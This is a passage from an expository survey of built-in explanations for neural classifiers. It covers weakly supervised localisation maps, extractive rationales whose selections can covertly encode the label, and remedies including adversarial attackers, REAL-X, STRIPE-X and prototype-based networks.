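A map with a bright dog on a dark lawn looks like an extractive rationale, but log-sum-exp uses every position to compute the image score, and that difference matters for an explanation. In the example with r = 1, raising one of the zeros to 3 lifts the image score from 2.67 to 2.95, although that position would still be dimmer than the first. At r = 5 the same change adds only about 0.001, but a photograph has hundreds of positions, and many middling scores can add up.

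Each position's score also depends on the surrounding patch of pixels, so a high "train" score on a wheel may come partly from the rail beneath it. The mixed word vectors in a transformer have the same problem. Extracting the high-scoring pixels afterwards would not undo the mixing.

The raw scores are a built-in explanation in a limited sense, because changing them would change the image score. Applying the priors to smooth the map has no such effect, since Pinheiro and Collobert do this after the network has computed the class probabilities. The smoothed map can help someone locate evidence, but it lacks the exclusion guarantee of a hard rationale.

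### Trains on rails

Learning from image labels works when the background varies. If every photograph of a train shows rails and no other photograph does, "contains rails" predicts the label as well as "contains a train", and no amount of such data can separate the two. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, tested a remedy that takes little human labeling. They collected the network's internal vectors for all the image regions it assigned to "train" and clustered them by similarity. A person looked at heat maps of each cluster on about a dozen photographs and selected the clusters that showed trains. The method then removed regions that matched the other clusters.

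On Pascal VOC 2012, only "boat" and "train" had serious distractors of this kind. After the clicks and a new round of training, intersection over union for trains rose by 10.0 points on the validation photographs and 18.9 on the test photographs, and for boats by 12.9 and 14.2. In a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the annotator found a distractor in 182 of them, and the whole job took less than six hours. For speedboats, the share of correctly placed boxes rose from 42% to 80%.

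The clusters show that the network already represented trains and rails differently, but nothing led it to favour one over the other. Deleting the rails plainly improves the segmentation, but it may make the explanation worse, because the classifier in the 1,000-class experiment stayed the same. If it relied on water to recognise speedboats, it still did so after the water disappeared from the map. A faithful map would still show the water, just as Dai and Goebel's rationale would include the hospital's name.

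Newer classifiers have the same weakness. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) studied CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs to match photographs with text. They used an image editor to put 33 kinds of object, from zebras to dishwashers, in front of 20 backgrounds. Across all the pictures with a railway track, CLIP's most frequent answers were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". The test was designed to be difficult, however, and on ordinary photographs they attributed only about 9% of CLIP's errors to the background. Confusion between similar-looking classes was much more common.

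### Segmentation from image labels now

*DiCLIP* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method today, which has three steps. A classifier produces a rough map for each class, further processing turns the maps into provisional outlines, and a segmentation network trains on those outlines as if people had drawn them. Yang and colleagues make the rough maps by comparing CLIP's vectors for image patches with its vectors for class names, and sharpen them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose internal vectors keep different objects further apart. Their system reached 78.8% on the Pascal VOC 2012 validation photographs, nearly twice Pinheiro and Collobert's best result.

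Their breakdown by class suggests where some of the progress came from. For each class, they divide the number of pixels wrongly given that label by the number correctly given it. On photographs with a single kind of object, the ratio for trains was between 0.48 and 0.62 for five recent methods that learn without text, and between 0.07 and 0.13 for three methods built on CLIP, including their own. The ratio doesn't measure how many of the wrong pixels were rails. Still, captions can mention trains or rails without the other, which may supply some of the information that the image labels lack.

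*TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further in this direction. It starts from SAM3, a model already trained to outline whatever a short phrase names. Given only the class names, SAM3 scores 83.5% on the same photographs without training on their labels. Zhu and colleagues found that its outlines were mostly good and that its errors came from naming objects wrongly or missing them altogether. On a harder benchmark, giving SAM3's own outlines the correct names raised the score by 47.2 points. *TAG* therefore uses image labels only to correct SAM3's predictions of which classes are present, leaving the original weights fixed, and reaches 89.5% on Pascal VOC.

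The outlines in the best current results "from image labels" come from another source. They are also less useful as explanations. In Pinheiro and Collobert's network, the position scores at least produced the classification, whereas an outline of a train from SAM3 shows where the train is but not which pixels led any classifier to label the image "train".

### Image classifiers that select first

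A separate line of work applies the selector and predictor from text classification to photographs, as Dai and Goebel did with square patches. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters at what stage the unselected part is removed. Their selector learns from class labels to divide a photograph into background and a few recurring parts, such as an animal's head or body. It then merges the parts into a mask of ones and zeros. In what Aniraj and colleagues call early masking, the predictor is a transformer whose attention to and from the background patches is exactly zero in every layer. In late masking, a network first processes the whole photograph, and the mask applies only to its final vectors.

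The classifiers were trained on photographs of 200 bird species and tested on the same birds with misleading backgrounds. An ordinary fine-tuned transformer's accuracy fell from 91.6% on normal photographs to 68.4% on the misleading backgrounds, where late masking with learned parts reached 76.0% and early masking 86.1%. Better masks, from a segmentation network trained on outlines, raised early masking to 88.8%, but late masking reached only 74.8% with them because the vectors for the bird already contained information about the background by the final layer.

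Soft masks reduced the early design's accuracy much less, from 86.1% to 85.7%. But a small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the dimmed pixels don't matter. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, examined COMET, an earlier method that darkens unimportant pixels without removing them. It was 88.4% accurate on a set of photographs in ten classes, and 88.0% accurate when they inverted the mask to darken the supposedly important pixels instead. A dark pixel looks empty to a person, but its values still differ from those of its neighbours, and a network can use the differences.

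Hard selection also has a loophole, because the pixels that remain can hold nearly the same information as the removed pixels beside them. Vandenhirtz and Vogt gave a classifier an evenly spaced 40% of the pixels in each photograph, chosen without regard to importance, and it was still 86.8% accurate. Their method, P2P, therefore keeps or removes whole superpixels. It starts with a small part of the photograph and allows more until the predictor gives one class a probability of at least 0.99 (0.8 for the largest dataset). Using about 40% of each photograph, P2P was 89.5% accurate, compared with 89.4% for an unrestricted classifier. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, it used about half of each photograph and was 68.7% accurate, compared with 71.2% for the unrestricted classifier.

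Some efficient vision transformers also drop background patches, but without the same guarantee. The 2026 paper *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* describes one that merges the patches that receive the least attention into a weighted average and keeps that average, so the background can still contribute to the prediction.

Hard, early masking does not force the selected region to be the object. On the ten-class photographs, only 47% of the pixels P2P selected lay on the labelled object, compared with the 25% that random selection would have given. Aniraj and colleagues saw a clearer case when they trained a classifier on photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors, and tested it only on indoor photographs. When they allowed eight parts, one consistently covered pieces of the room, presumably because a room was good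 evidence for "cat" in training. Since each part corresponds to much the same thing in every photograph, a person can spot such a part in a few examples and withhold it from the predictor. Withholding the room part raised accuracy on the harder class from 78.8% to 81.7%, while removing any other part lowered it or made no difference.

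## When the selection itself carries the answer

Even when unselected input can affect the output only through the selection, the selection can carry a lot of information. An image in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so a selector that keeps just one has 784 choices, and ten are enough to encode the digit. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues limited L2X, an existing design whose selector and predictor learn together, to one pixel per image. It still identified 96.0% of the digits. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so the selector had to recognise the digit from the whole image and encode the answer in its choice of pixel.

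Jethani and colleagues also proved that the usual training objective favours such codes. If the inputs together determine the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the selector with the best possible score keeps at most one input. A code needs fewer inputs than evidence does, so the length penalty rewards it. When the label is uncertain, different combinations of selected inputs can encode different probabilities.

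### The first word or the first two

Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. In it, an ordinary black box classifies whole reviews as positive or negative. A selector then picks the first word of the review if the black box's output is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A predictor trained to reproduce that output from the selected words only has to count them.

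The argument has three premises. First, this system is a genuine extractive classifier, since the exclusion guarantee holds and changing the selection changes the output. Second, it is as accurate as the black box, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal a problem. Third, a rationale such as "The acting" doesn't explain why a review is negative, because the reason lies somewhere in the black box. A classifier can therefore have the right structure and high accuracy while its rationales explain nothing.

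Anyone who saw a few of these rationales would become suspicious, so Zheng and colleagues describe a version that is harder to spot. The selector picks the three most positive words in the review if the black box answers "positive", and the three most negative if it answers "negative". Suppose the review says "A clever script, a charming lead and lovely music cannot rescue a dull, shapeless, overlong film." The rationale is "dull", "shapeless" and "overlong" if the black box answers "negative", and "clever", "charming" and "lovely" if it answers "positive". Either set looks like a good reason, and the predictor would give the matching answer for either, but the black box's answer determined which set was selected.

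A single network can learn to imitate the black box and its selector together, which leaves an ordinary selector and predictor with no separate black box. Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible selector could learn the same behaviour in normal training, without anyone intending it. They conclude that accepting a rationale without understanding why the selector chose it is no different from accepting a black box's prediction.

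One reply is that a possible failure need not be common. This is a fair objection to the thought experiment on its own, and only tests on trained models can settle it. Another reply is that the conclusion goes further than the premises allow. In both versions, the problem arises because the choice of words carries information about the label that the words themselves do not. A selector could be completely opaque without adding such information.

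Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. Let v be a set of positions in the text and a the words found there. A selection is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

p(Y | the selector chose v, and v contains a) ≠ p(Y | v contains a).

Suppose half of all reviews that begin with "The" are positive. If the selector picks just that word, and does so only when the answer is "positive", the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. For the three negative words, the right side might already be 0.9, so the gap is smaller and harder to notice, but the selection still encodes the answer. A selector that always picks the first ten words never encodes the answer, because its choice is the same for every review.

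When a selection does not encode, the words shown to a reader support the prediction as strongly as the selection does, however the selector found them. Those words are enough to show what evidence the prediction rests on, but to predict how the classifier will label the next review, people also need to understand the selector, as Zheng and colleagues argue.

### How training arrives at a code

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues named this failure "degeneration." The selector and predictor learn to use trivial features, such as punctuation or position, to signal the label. For example, the selector might pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. These rationales are as short as possible and always sufficient to predict the label, so the basic objective doesn't penalize them.

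Liu and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how such a signal can develop from data that contain no misleading pattern. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. If the selector picks the full stop in 80 of the positive reviews and 20 of the negative ones, then 80 of the 100 rationales with a full stop are positive, and 80 of the 100 without one are negative. A predictor that only checks the rationale for a full stop is therefore right 80% of the time.

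The imbalance can arise by chance in an untrained selector. But once the predictor treats a full stop as a positive sign, selecting it lowers the loss on positive reviews and raises it on negative ones, so training pushes the selector from 80 and 20 towards 100 and 0. Previous work treated the selected texts as a sample from the ordinary distribution of texts and labels, but they come from that distribution after a particular selector has filtered it. Liu and colleagues show a beer review, which they say they cherry-picked, from which a trained selector picked only "." and the predictor correctly answered "positive".

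To test whether the selection itself can carry the answer, researchers trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review but did not reward it for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these arbitrary fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data for beer aroma, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. When the full-text predictor received the same fragments, it was right only about 58% of the time, which suggests that they contained little sentiment. The fragment-trained predictor did poorly on the validation reviews, which neither predictor had trained on.

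This is weaker evidence for the full-stop story than it first appears. The poor validation result points to overfitting, and Liu and colleagues also conclude that the predictor had learned accidental features of the training fragments. Nothing would lead a selector that ignores the label to develop a code that works on new reviews. The 58% may also underestimate how much information about the label the fragments contain, because the full-text predictor had never trained on fragments. When Yu and colleagues trained a classifier on randomly selected words from reviews of beer appearance, it reached 65.7% with 10% of the words and 72.3% with 20%, compared with 87.6% for full reviews. Liu and colleagues' experiment does establish that a predictor will fit meaningless fragments if it receives nothing better. That is the first half of the feedback loop, and evidence for the second half has to come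 from selectors trained in the normal way.

### Signals in trained models

Yu and colleagues found a likely case in the original design by Lei and colleagues. They trained the model on passages about a beer's appearance and let it select at most 20% of the words, in no more than three pieces. It tended to pick colours, such as "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that went on to praise the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these passages begin with a colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a good rating and others a bad one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full passage. However, colour is part of a beer's appearance and may itself affect the rating, so the choice of words alone doesn't prove that the selector was signalling the answer.

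Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes more directly. They took trained extractive classifiers, discarded the words, and kept only the pattern of selected and unselected positions. They then trained a second network to predict the classifier's decision from that pattern. For Lei and colleagues' design, the predictions were right 69.1% of the time on full film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% of the time on news topics (chance is 25%). For FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor separately, the figures were 54.2% and 35.4%. The pattern therefore still carries some information about the decision under separate training, perhaps because FRESH takes its importance scores from a classifier that has already learned the labels.

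These results show that the pattern contains information about the decision, but as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they don't show that the predictor uses it. Guessing is also an easy baseline to beat if a classifier gives some answers more often than others. Still, the exclusion guarantee doesn't prevent the predictor from using the pattern. Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanation" for a rationale that informs the predictor in a way its readers would not expect. The signal can also lie in the selected text, for example in the number of commas or capital letters. On news topics, such counts predicted the classifiers' decisions 43% to 48% of the time when taken from the rationales, compared with 41% when taken from the full text. The selector can also indicate a default class by leaving out the evidence for every other class.

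A rationale can mislead even if the predictor reads it in the obvious way. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that says "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In their example, "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data, and "disappointed" less so, because people also write "not disappointed". A selector trained to imitate human rationales has learned that people don't cite a country as a reason, so it classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but sends the predictor "disappointed". The selector sends that word only when it has already decided that a review is negative, so the predictor can treat the word as near-certain evidence of a negative review. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but a reader would conclude that the classifier had only misinterpreted "disappointed".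 Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

Jethani and colleagues also found that a selector can omit a relevant input even when everything it picks is relevant. When a patient arrives with chest pain, a blood test for troponin indicates whether the heart is injured. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of dying. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin result, choose the right image and leave out the blood test, because the predictor can infer the result from the type of image it receives. Jethani and colleagues proved that joint training with a length penalty favors omitting inputs that only determine which other inputs matter. A doctor would then see the heart scan without the troponin result that made it relevant.

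Post-hoc explanations can also hide information through selection. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note that reads "pt denies chest pain". A method that highlights only the evidence for one outcome might omit "denies", making a patient with a 55% chance of readmission appear to have an 80% chance.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, readers usually take a rationale either as a summary made before the decision or as evidence for a decision already made. An extractive classifier's rationale isn't guaranteed to be either. The selector may already have determined the label when it picks the words, in which case they aren't a neutral summary, and nothing checks them against that hidden decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also count lower accuracy as a failure, since people can mark the reasons for a judgment without judging any worse. In their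 comparison across nine datasets, extractive designs often made 10% to 90% more errors than a similar classifier given the full text, and on one dataset they made nearly three times as many.

### Small edits, different rationales

People who understand a selector should be able to predict how it would respond to a small change in the text. Zheng and colleagues tested this on film-review sentences with two designs, the sampled selector of Lei and colleagues and the differentiable gates of Bastings and colleagues. Each edit replaced one noun, verb or adjective with a word of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative" or "strong" with "solid". They used a language model to propose the replacements and filtered them by comparing dictionary meanings. Graduate students checked 100 of the edits and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that in all 91 the original rationale still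 justified the prediction.

Zheng and colleagues then counted only the edits that left the classifier's prediction unchanged. The rationale changed after 33.5% of these edits with the differentiable gates and 22.6% with the sampled selector, usually by one word.

The two designs differed more in where the changes happened. With the sampled selector, 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word, which a person could more or less anticipate. With the gates, only 29.6% were, and the other changes were often five or more words away. The changes were also spread over many sentences rather than concentrated in a few unstable ones. For the sampled selector, nouns and verbs made up 73% of the changes but only 50% of the selected words, while adjectives and adverbs, which express most of the sentiment, were steadier.

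Part of the difference between the designs may come from counting partly open gates as selected, even though a gate that moves from 0 to 0.01 hardly affects the predictor. The test shows that the selector responds to differences that people consider irrelevant, but this instability is not evidence that the selector is encoding the answer. A sentence may contain two equally good phrases, and a selector that switches between them could be giving accurate evidence each time.

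In a small user study, graduate students with a background in machine learning saw ten examples of how a selector had responded to edits. They then answered 20 questions, each showing an edited sentence with two possible pairs of rationales, and tried to pick the real pair. They were right in 45 of 80 answers (56%), a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in six. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people did not understand the selector. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but with so few answers it is also consistent with a modest ability to predict the selector. The students also had only ten examples to learn from.

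### Checking the leftover words

Yu and colleagues' remedy is a second predictor that tries to recover the label from the unselected words. Let L be the main predictor's error, Lᶜ the second predictor's error and h the margin that should separate them. The selector pays an additional penalty of

max(L − Lᶜ + h, 0).

If h is 0.5, L is 0.3 and Lᶜ is 0.4, the penalty is 0.4. It falls to zero once the selector has taken enough evidence out of the leftovers to raise Lᶜ to 0.8. The penalty blocks the code based on first and last words, because that code leaves almost all the evidence in the leftovers, where the second predictor can use it.

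The penalty mattered most for a selector that received a predicted label along with the text. Yu and colleagues added the label to improve accuracy, but it also made it easier for the selector to learn a code. On passages about beer appearance, this version without the penalty predicted the rating with 87.0% accuracy from its rationales, and a second predictor reached 85.8% from the unselected text. With the penalty, these accuracies were 85.3% and 73.6%. Lei and colleagues' original design changed little, from 81.4% and 74.6% to 82.9% and 73.2%. Two people also tried to guess the rating from the unselected text. They were right 63.5% of the time with the original design and 58.0% with the penalised selector that received a predicted label. A score of 50% would mean that no usable evidence remained.

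Yu and colleagues proved that a sufficient, comprehensive and compact selection achieves the best score under their objective. The proof doesn't show that every selection with the best score is free of codes. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a selector could pick all the real evidence and add either the first word or the first two words as a signal. If the predictor reads only the signal, the unselected words contain nothing useful and the rationale looks better than before.

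Puli and colleagues give an example that passes the check without any padding. Suppose we toss three fair coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is tails, it matches b 90% of the time. The selector looks at c and then shows the predictor either a or b. If it shows a, and a is heads, the predictor gives "heads" a probability of 90%, because it has learned that a appears only when c is heads. Someone who knew only that a was heads should say 70%, because a matches the label 90% of the time when c is heads but only 50% of the time when c is tails. Yet the unselected coins, b and c, don't help predict the label without a, so this selection gets a perfect score on a test of what was left out. Coin c corresponds to the troponin result, and the explanation never shows it.

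### A shared encoder and an attacker

Another remedy is to make the selector and predictor share an encoder, the network that turns words into vectors. In this design, called FR, the two parts are meant to constrain each other, which should make it harder for them to settle on a private code. Liu and colleagues describe it as the most successful of the earlier methods against degeneration. It usually brings rationales closer to the words that people mark, but not always. With about 20% of the text selected, agreement on beer aroma rose from an F1 of 49.8 to 69.4, while agreement on palate fell from 58.8 to 51.7. A private code is also still possible with a shared encoder, because the selector still reads the whole text and the predictor can still learn what the selector's choices mean.

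Liu and colleagues' remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which selects words that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a positive sign, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and make the predictor answer "positive". Training then teaches the predictor to give each class an equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection. Real evidence should be harder to attack, since most negative reviews don't contain a phrase like "gorgeous amber colour".

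Some do, of course, and the predictor should not learn to ignore praise altogether. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a given phrase and P₂ the share of negative reviews that do. Liu and colleagues consider the worst case, in which the selector always picks the phrase from positive reviews and the attacker always picks it from negative ones. The predictor's probability of "positive" for the phrase then settles at

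1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂).

This is at least 0.75 for any phrase that is no less common in positive reviews than in negative ones, so real evidence remains useful under the attack. A full stop that appears in every review has P₁ = P₂ = 1, which also gives 0.75, so the attack weakens the code without eliminating it. But the selector has an incentive to switch from the full stop to real evidence, which does better. A phrase found in all positive reviews and a tenth of negative ones settles at about 0.95.

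In practice, the effect seems stronger than this worst case suggests. An attacker trained against the basic design changed the predictor's answer very often on all three beer datasets, which is good evidence that ordinary joint training produces exploitable signals. After the predictor trained against the attacker, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, about what random answers would give.

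The table shows how well the rationales agreed with human marks (F1 out of 100) when each method selected about 10% of the text.

| Dataset | Basic design | Basic with attacker | Shared encoder | Shared encoder with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
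| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

The attacker helped in every row, but with the shared encoder the gain on the hotel reviews was sometimes tiny, and each figure comes from a single training run. Agreement with human marks is also an indirect measure of hidden signals, since a selector that decided from "Iran" but selected "disappointed" would score well. The attacker does little to prevent this, because "disappointed" really is more common in negative reviews and so survives the attack, as praise does in positive ones. The same applies to the three negative words in Zheng and colleagues' harder version. An attacker can, however, easily copy a code based on counting the first one or two words.

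### Training the predictor on random selections

A selector can signal the label through its choice of inputs only if the predictor learns the code. In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues therefore train the predictor on random selections, which keep each input with probability one half, instead of on the selector's choices. Because random selections don't depend on the label, the predictor cannot learn from them that a certain position means "seven". The selector then learns to pick inputs that help this predictor identify the label.

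The same idea can be used to test other methods. EVAL-X is a separate evaluator that is trained on random selections and then predicts the label from whatever a method has selected. On the handwritten digits, Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with two jointly trained methods, L2X and INVASE, and with BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the evaluator |
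|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

For L2X, the evaluator did little better than guessing among ten digits. The most informative comparison is between BASE-X and REAL-X, because they differ mainly in how the predictor was trained. On artificial data in which one variable determines which others matter, REAL-X always selected that variable, while the jointly trained methods did so 24% to 62% of the time. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selections gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the next method had 2.29.

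REAL-X, however, selected more irrelevant inputs on the artificial data than INVASE or BASE-X did. Its predictor also trains on selections that keep about half of the input, and almost never on one as small as a typical rationale, so it may be least reliable on the small selections that matter most.

Puli and colleagues also found a gap in the evaluator's protection. They proved that the selection with the best score under EVAL-X never encodes, but only if there is no limit on its size. If the selector may show just one of the three coins and uses c to choose between a and b, the evaluator gives the better-supported label a probability of 70%. If the selector always shows c, it encodes nothing, but the evaluator can do no better than 50%. The encoding selection therefore scores higher. Rationales always have some limit on their size, so this is the normal situation.

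Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, adds a measure of how much the choice of positions reveals about the label once the selected content is known. This measure is zero exactly when a selection is non-encoding, and they proved that STRIPE-X ranks every non-encoding selection above every encoding one. This is the strongest guarantee among these remedies, but it applies to exact probabilities, which a model has to estimate in practice. They also found encoding in explanations that large language models had written for the sentiment of film reviews when they applied the score to them.

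### Deciding before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg would reverse the order of the steps. In what they call predict-select-verify, the predictor first classifies the full text. The selector then picks some words, and the predictor classifies those words alone to confirm that they lead to the same answer. Because the predictor has already made its decision from the full text, the choice of words can't determine that decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer.

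Zheng and colleagues object that the confirming step gives the predictor a text full of gaps, to which it may respond arbitrarily. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipate this by using a language model that learned to fill in missing words and by including randomly masked texts in its further training. Many different selections may also pass the confirming step, so passing shows that the chosen words are enough for the decision, but the predictor may not have relied on them when it read the full text.

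The larger drawback of predict-select-verify is that it no longer guarantees that excluded words have no effect on the prediction, since every word can now affect it directly. Changing the rationale would also not change the prediction, so the method produces post-hoc explanations, with a check that the selected words are sufficient.

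## Comparing an input with whole past cases

The other way to build an explanation into a classifier is case-based reasoning. *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning* (Kolodner, 1992) describes it as using old experiences to understand and solve new problems. A doctor who sees an unusual combination of symptoms may remember an earlier patient who had them and start from that patient's diagnosis, but must still check that it fits. Early programs worked similarly. CHEF, which invented recipes, adapted its recipe for chicken and snow peas to create one for beef and broccoli. It swapped the ingredients, deleted the step of boning the chicken and increased the cooking time for the broccoli.

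Kolodner considers recalling the right case the core of the method. Classification is simpler than CHEF's task because old labels can be reused without adaptation, but it still requires a way to determine which cases are alike.

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) compares inputs with whole past cases without using a neural network. It sorts cases into clusters and describes each cluster by one real case, the prototype, and a short list of the features that matter. In a set of recipes, one cluster had "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype and beer, chili powder and tomato as its important ingredients. In a study, 24 participants read the ingredients of a recipe and tried to assign it to the right cluster. They were right 85.9% of the time when each cluster was represented by its prototype's ingredients, and 71.3% when it was represented by an equally long list of top ingredients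 from a standard topic model. The participants did not see which ingredients the model had marked as important, so the advantage came from seeing a real recipe.

Unlike a cooking ingredient, a single pixel means almost nothing to a person. A classifier that used the model's clusters as input was only about 77% accurate on handwritten digits, with 70 examples of each digit. Li and colleagues instead compare cases in a latent space, which a neural network learns along with the prototypes.

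### What counts as a prototype

The simplest case-based classifier is k-nearest neighbours. It stores every training example, finds the k examples closest to the new input and gives the input their most common label. Rudin and colleagues point out that this takes many distance calculations and that the nearest neighbour may represent its class poorly. With the 55,000 training digits that Li and colleagues used, each prediction would need 55,000 distance calculations, and a badly written 4 might match another badly written 4, from which a reader would learn little about the class. A prototype classifier instead compares the input with a small fixed set of prototypes, 15 in Li and colleagues' network.

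There are several ways to get a set of prototypes. Jacob Bien and Robert Tibshirani selected them from the training examples. An older method, learning vector quantization, moves each prototype towards nearby training examples of its own class and away from those of other classes, so a prototype may end up where there is no training example.

In few-shot learning, where a classifier must recognise new classes from a handful of examples, "prototype" usually means an average. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) uses the mean of the latent vectors of a class's few labelled examples. With one example per class, the prototype is that example's vector, and the network told five unfamiliar handwritten characters apart with 98.8% accuracy. With more examples, the mean may not resemble any of them. For instance, if sevens with a crossbar lie at one end of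 a region and sevens without one lie at the other, their mean falls in the middle, where there may be no sevens. The mean can still be useful for classification, but it isn't a past case that anyone could look up.

Li and colleagues use the word "prototype" more strictly. Each of their prototypes should be very close or identical to a training example, and together the prototypes should represent the whole dataset. An ordinary training objective does not ensure either property, so they add a separate term for each.

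### From an image to a probability

The first of the network's two parts is an autoencoder. Its encoder, f, compresses an image x into a shorter vector z, and its decoder, g, rebuilds an approximation of x from z. For handwritten digits, z has 40 numbers, each between 0 and 1. The second part classifies the image using z alone, in three steps.

First, the prototype layer calculates the squared distance from z to each stored prototype p_j, which is also a list of 40 numbers:

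d_j = ‖z − p_j‖²

Next, a weight matrix W turns these distances into a score for each class k:

v_k = Σ_j W_kj d_j

Finally, softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(v_k) / Σ exp(v_k′)

where the sum runs over all the classes. The decoder plays no part in the prediction. It helps to shape the latent space during training, and afterwards it can turn a prototype's 40 numbers into a picture.

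The simplest version has one prototype per class and sets W to the negative identity matrix, −I. Each class's score is then the negative squared distance between the encoded input and that class's prototype, so the model predicts the class with the nearest prototype. Suppose the classes are 4 and 9 and the latent space has two dimensions. The encoder maps a new image to (1, 2), and the prototypes are at (1, 1) for 4 and (2, 3) for 9.

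| Class | Squared distance | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0² + 1² = 1 | −1 | 0.368 | 73% |
| 9 | 1² + 1² = 2 | −2 | 0.135 | 27% |

An explanation could show the two prototypes with their distances, and anyone could repeat the arithmetic. But only the difference between the squared distances affects the probabilities. If the squared distances were 101 and 102, the network would still give 4 a probability of 73%, even though the image would be nothing like either prototype. A reader therefore needs the distances as well as the probability.

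### Four terms in the training cost

Training adjusts the encoder, decoder, prototypes and weights together to lower

cost = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

where the λs set the importance of each added term (Li and colleagues use 0.05 for all three on the digits). E is the classification error, the average of −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example above, it would be 0.31 if the image were a 4 and 1.31 if it were a 9. R is the average squared difference between the pixels of an image and those of its reconstruction.

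The other two terms concern the prototypes. For m prototypes and n training examples,

R₁ = (1/m) Σ_j min_i ‖p_j − f(x_i)‖²

R₂ = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖f(x_i) − p_j‖²

R₁ averages the squared distance from each prototype to its nearest training example, and R₂ averages the squared distance from each training example to its nearest prototype. The formulas are similar but prevent different failures. Suppose the latent space is a line with four training examples, at 0, 1, 9 and 10.

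| Positions of the prototypes | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 36.25 |
| 0.5, 5 and 9.5 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

Prototypes at 0 and 1 are both real examples, so R₁ is perfect, but half the examples have no prototype nearby. In the next row, every example has a prototype nearby, so R₂ is low, but the prototype at 5 isn't close to any example. Only the last arrangement does well on both R₁ and R₂.

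Li and colleagues saw both failures in an experiment with computer-generated pictures of cars. The network had 11 prototypes and had to identify which of 11 angles, from −75° to 75°, a car was facing. With all four terms, the decoded prototypes looked like cars. Without R₁, they did not look like real images, whether or not R₂ was kept. When only R₂ was removed, some prototypes were similar to each other, and the set did not cover the range of inputs.

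This evidence consists of pictures, but work on much larger models provides numbers. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built language models of up to 1.6 billion parameters that predict each next word or piece of a word partly from its similarity to learned prototypes, with training terms modelled on R₁ and R₂. In a small version trained on children's stories, removing these terms reduced the average similarity between a prototype and its closest real example from 0.987 to 0.179, where 1 is the maximum, but hardly changed the prediction error (1.251 with the terms, 1.244 without). For a sentence about a birthday cake, the most influential prototype favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter" in the model trained with the terms, and "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" in the model trained without them.

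Good predictions therefore don't require meaningful prototypes, and making the prototypes meaningful made predictions only slightly worse here. Ley and colleagues use prototypes only at the output layer, and they treat each one as the centre of a cluster instead of moving it onto a real example. Their models also keep a second path to the output for whatever the prototypes miss. Removing this path raised the error by 0.64, while removing the prototypes raised it by 8.08, so the predictions relied mostly, but not entirely, on the prototypes.

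R₂ provides a prototype close enough to the input to be worth showing to someone. Li and colleagues say that it keeps the explanations faithful by making the network use nearby prototypes, but "faithful" seems to be the wrong word, because the distances would determine the score just as exactly without R₂.

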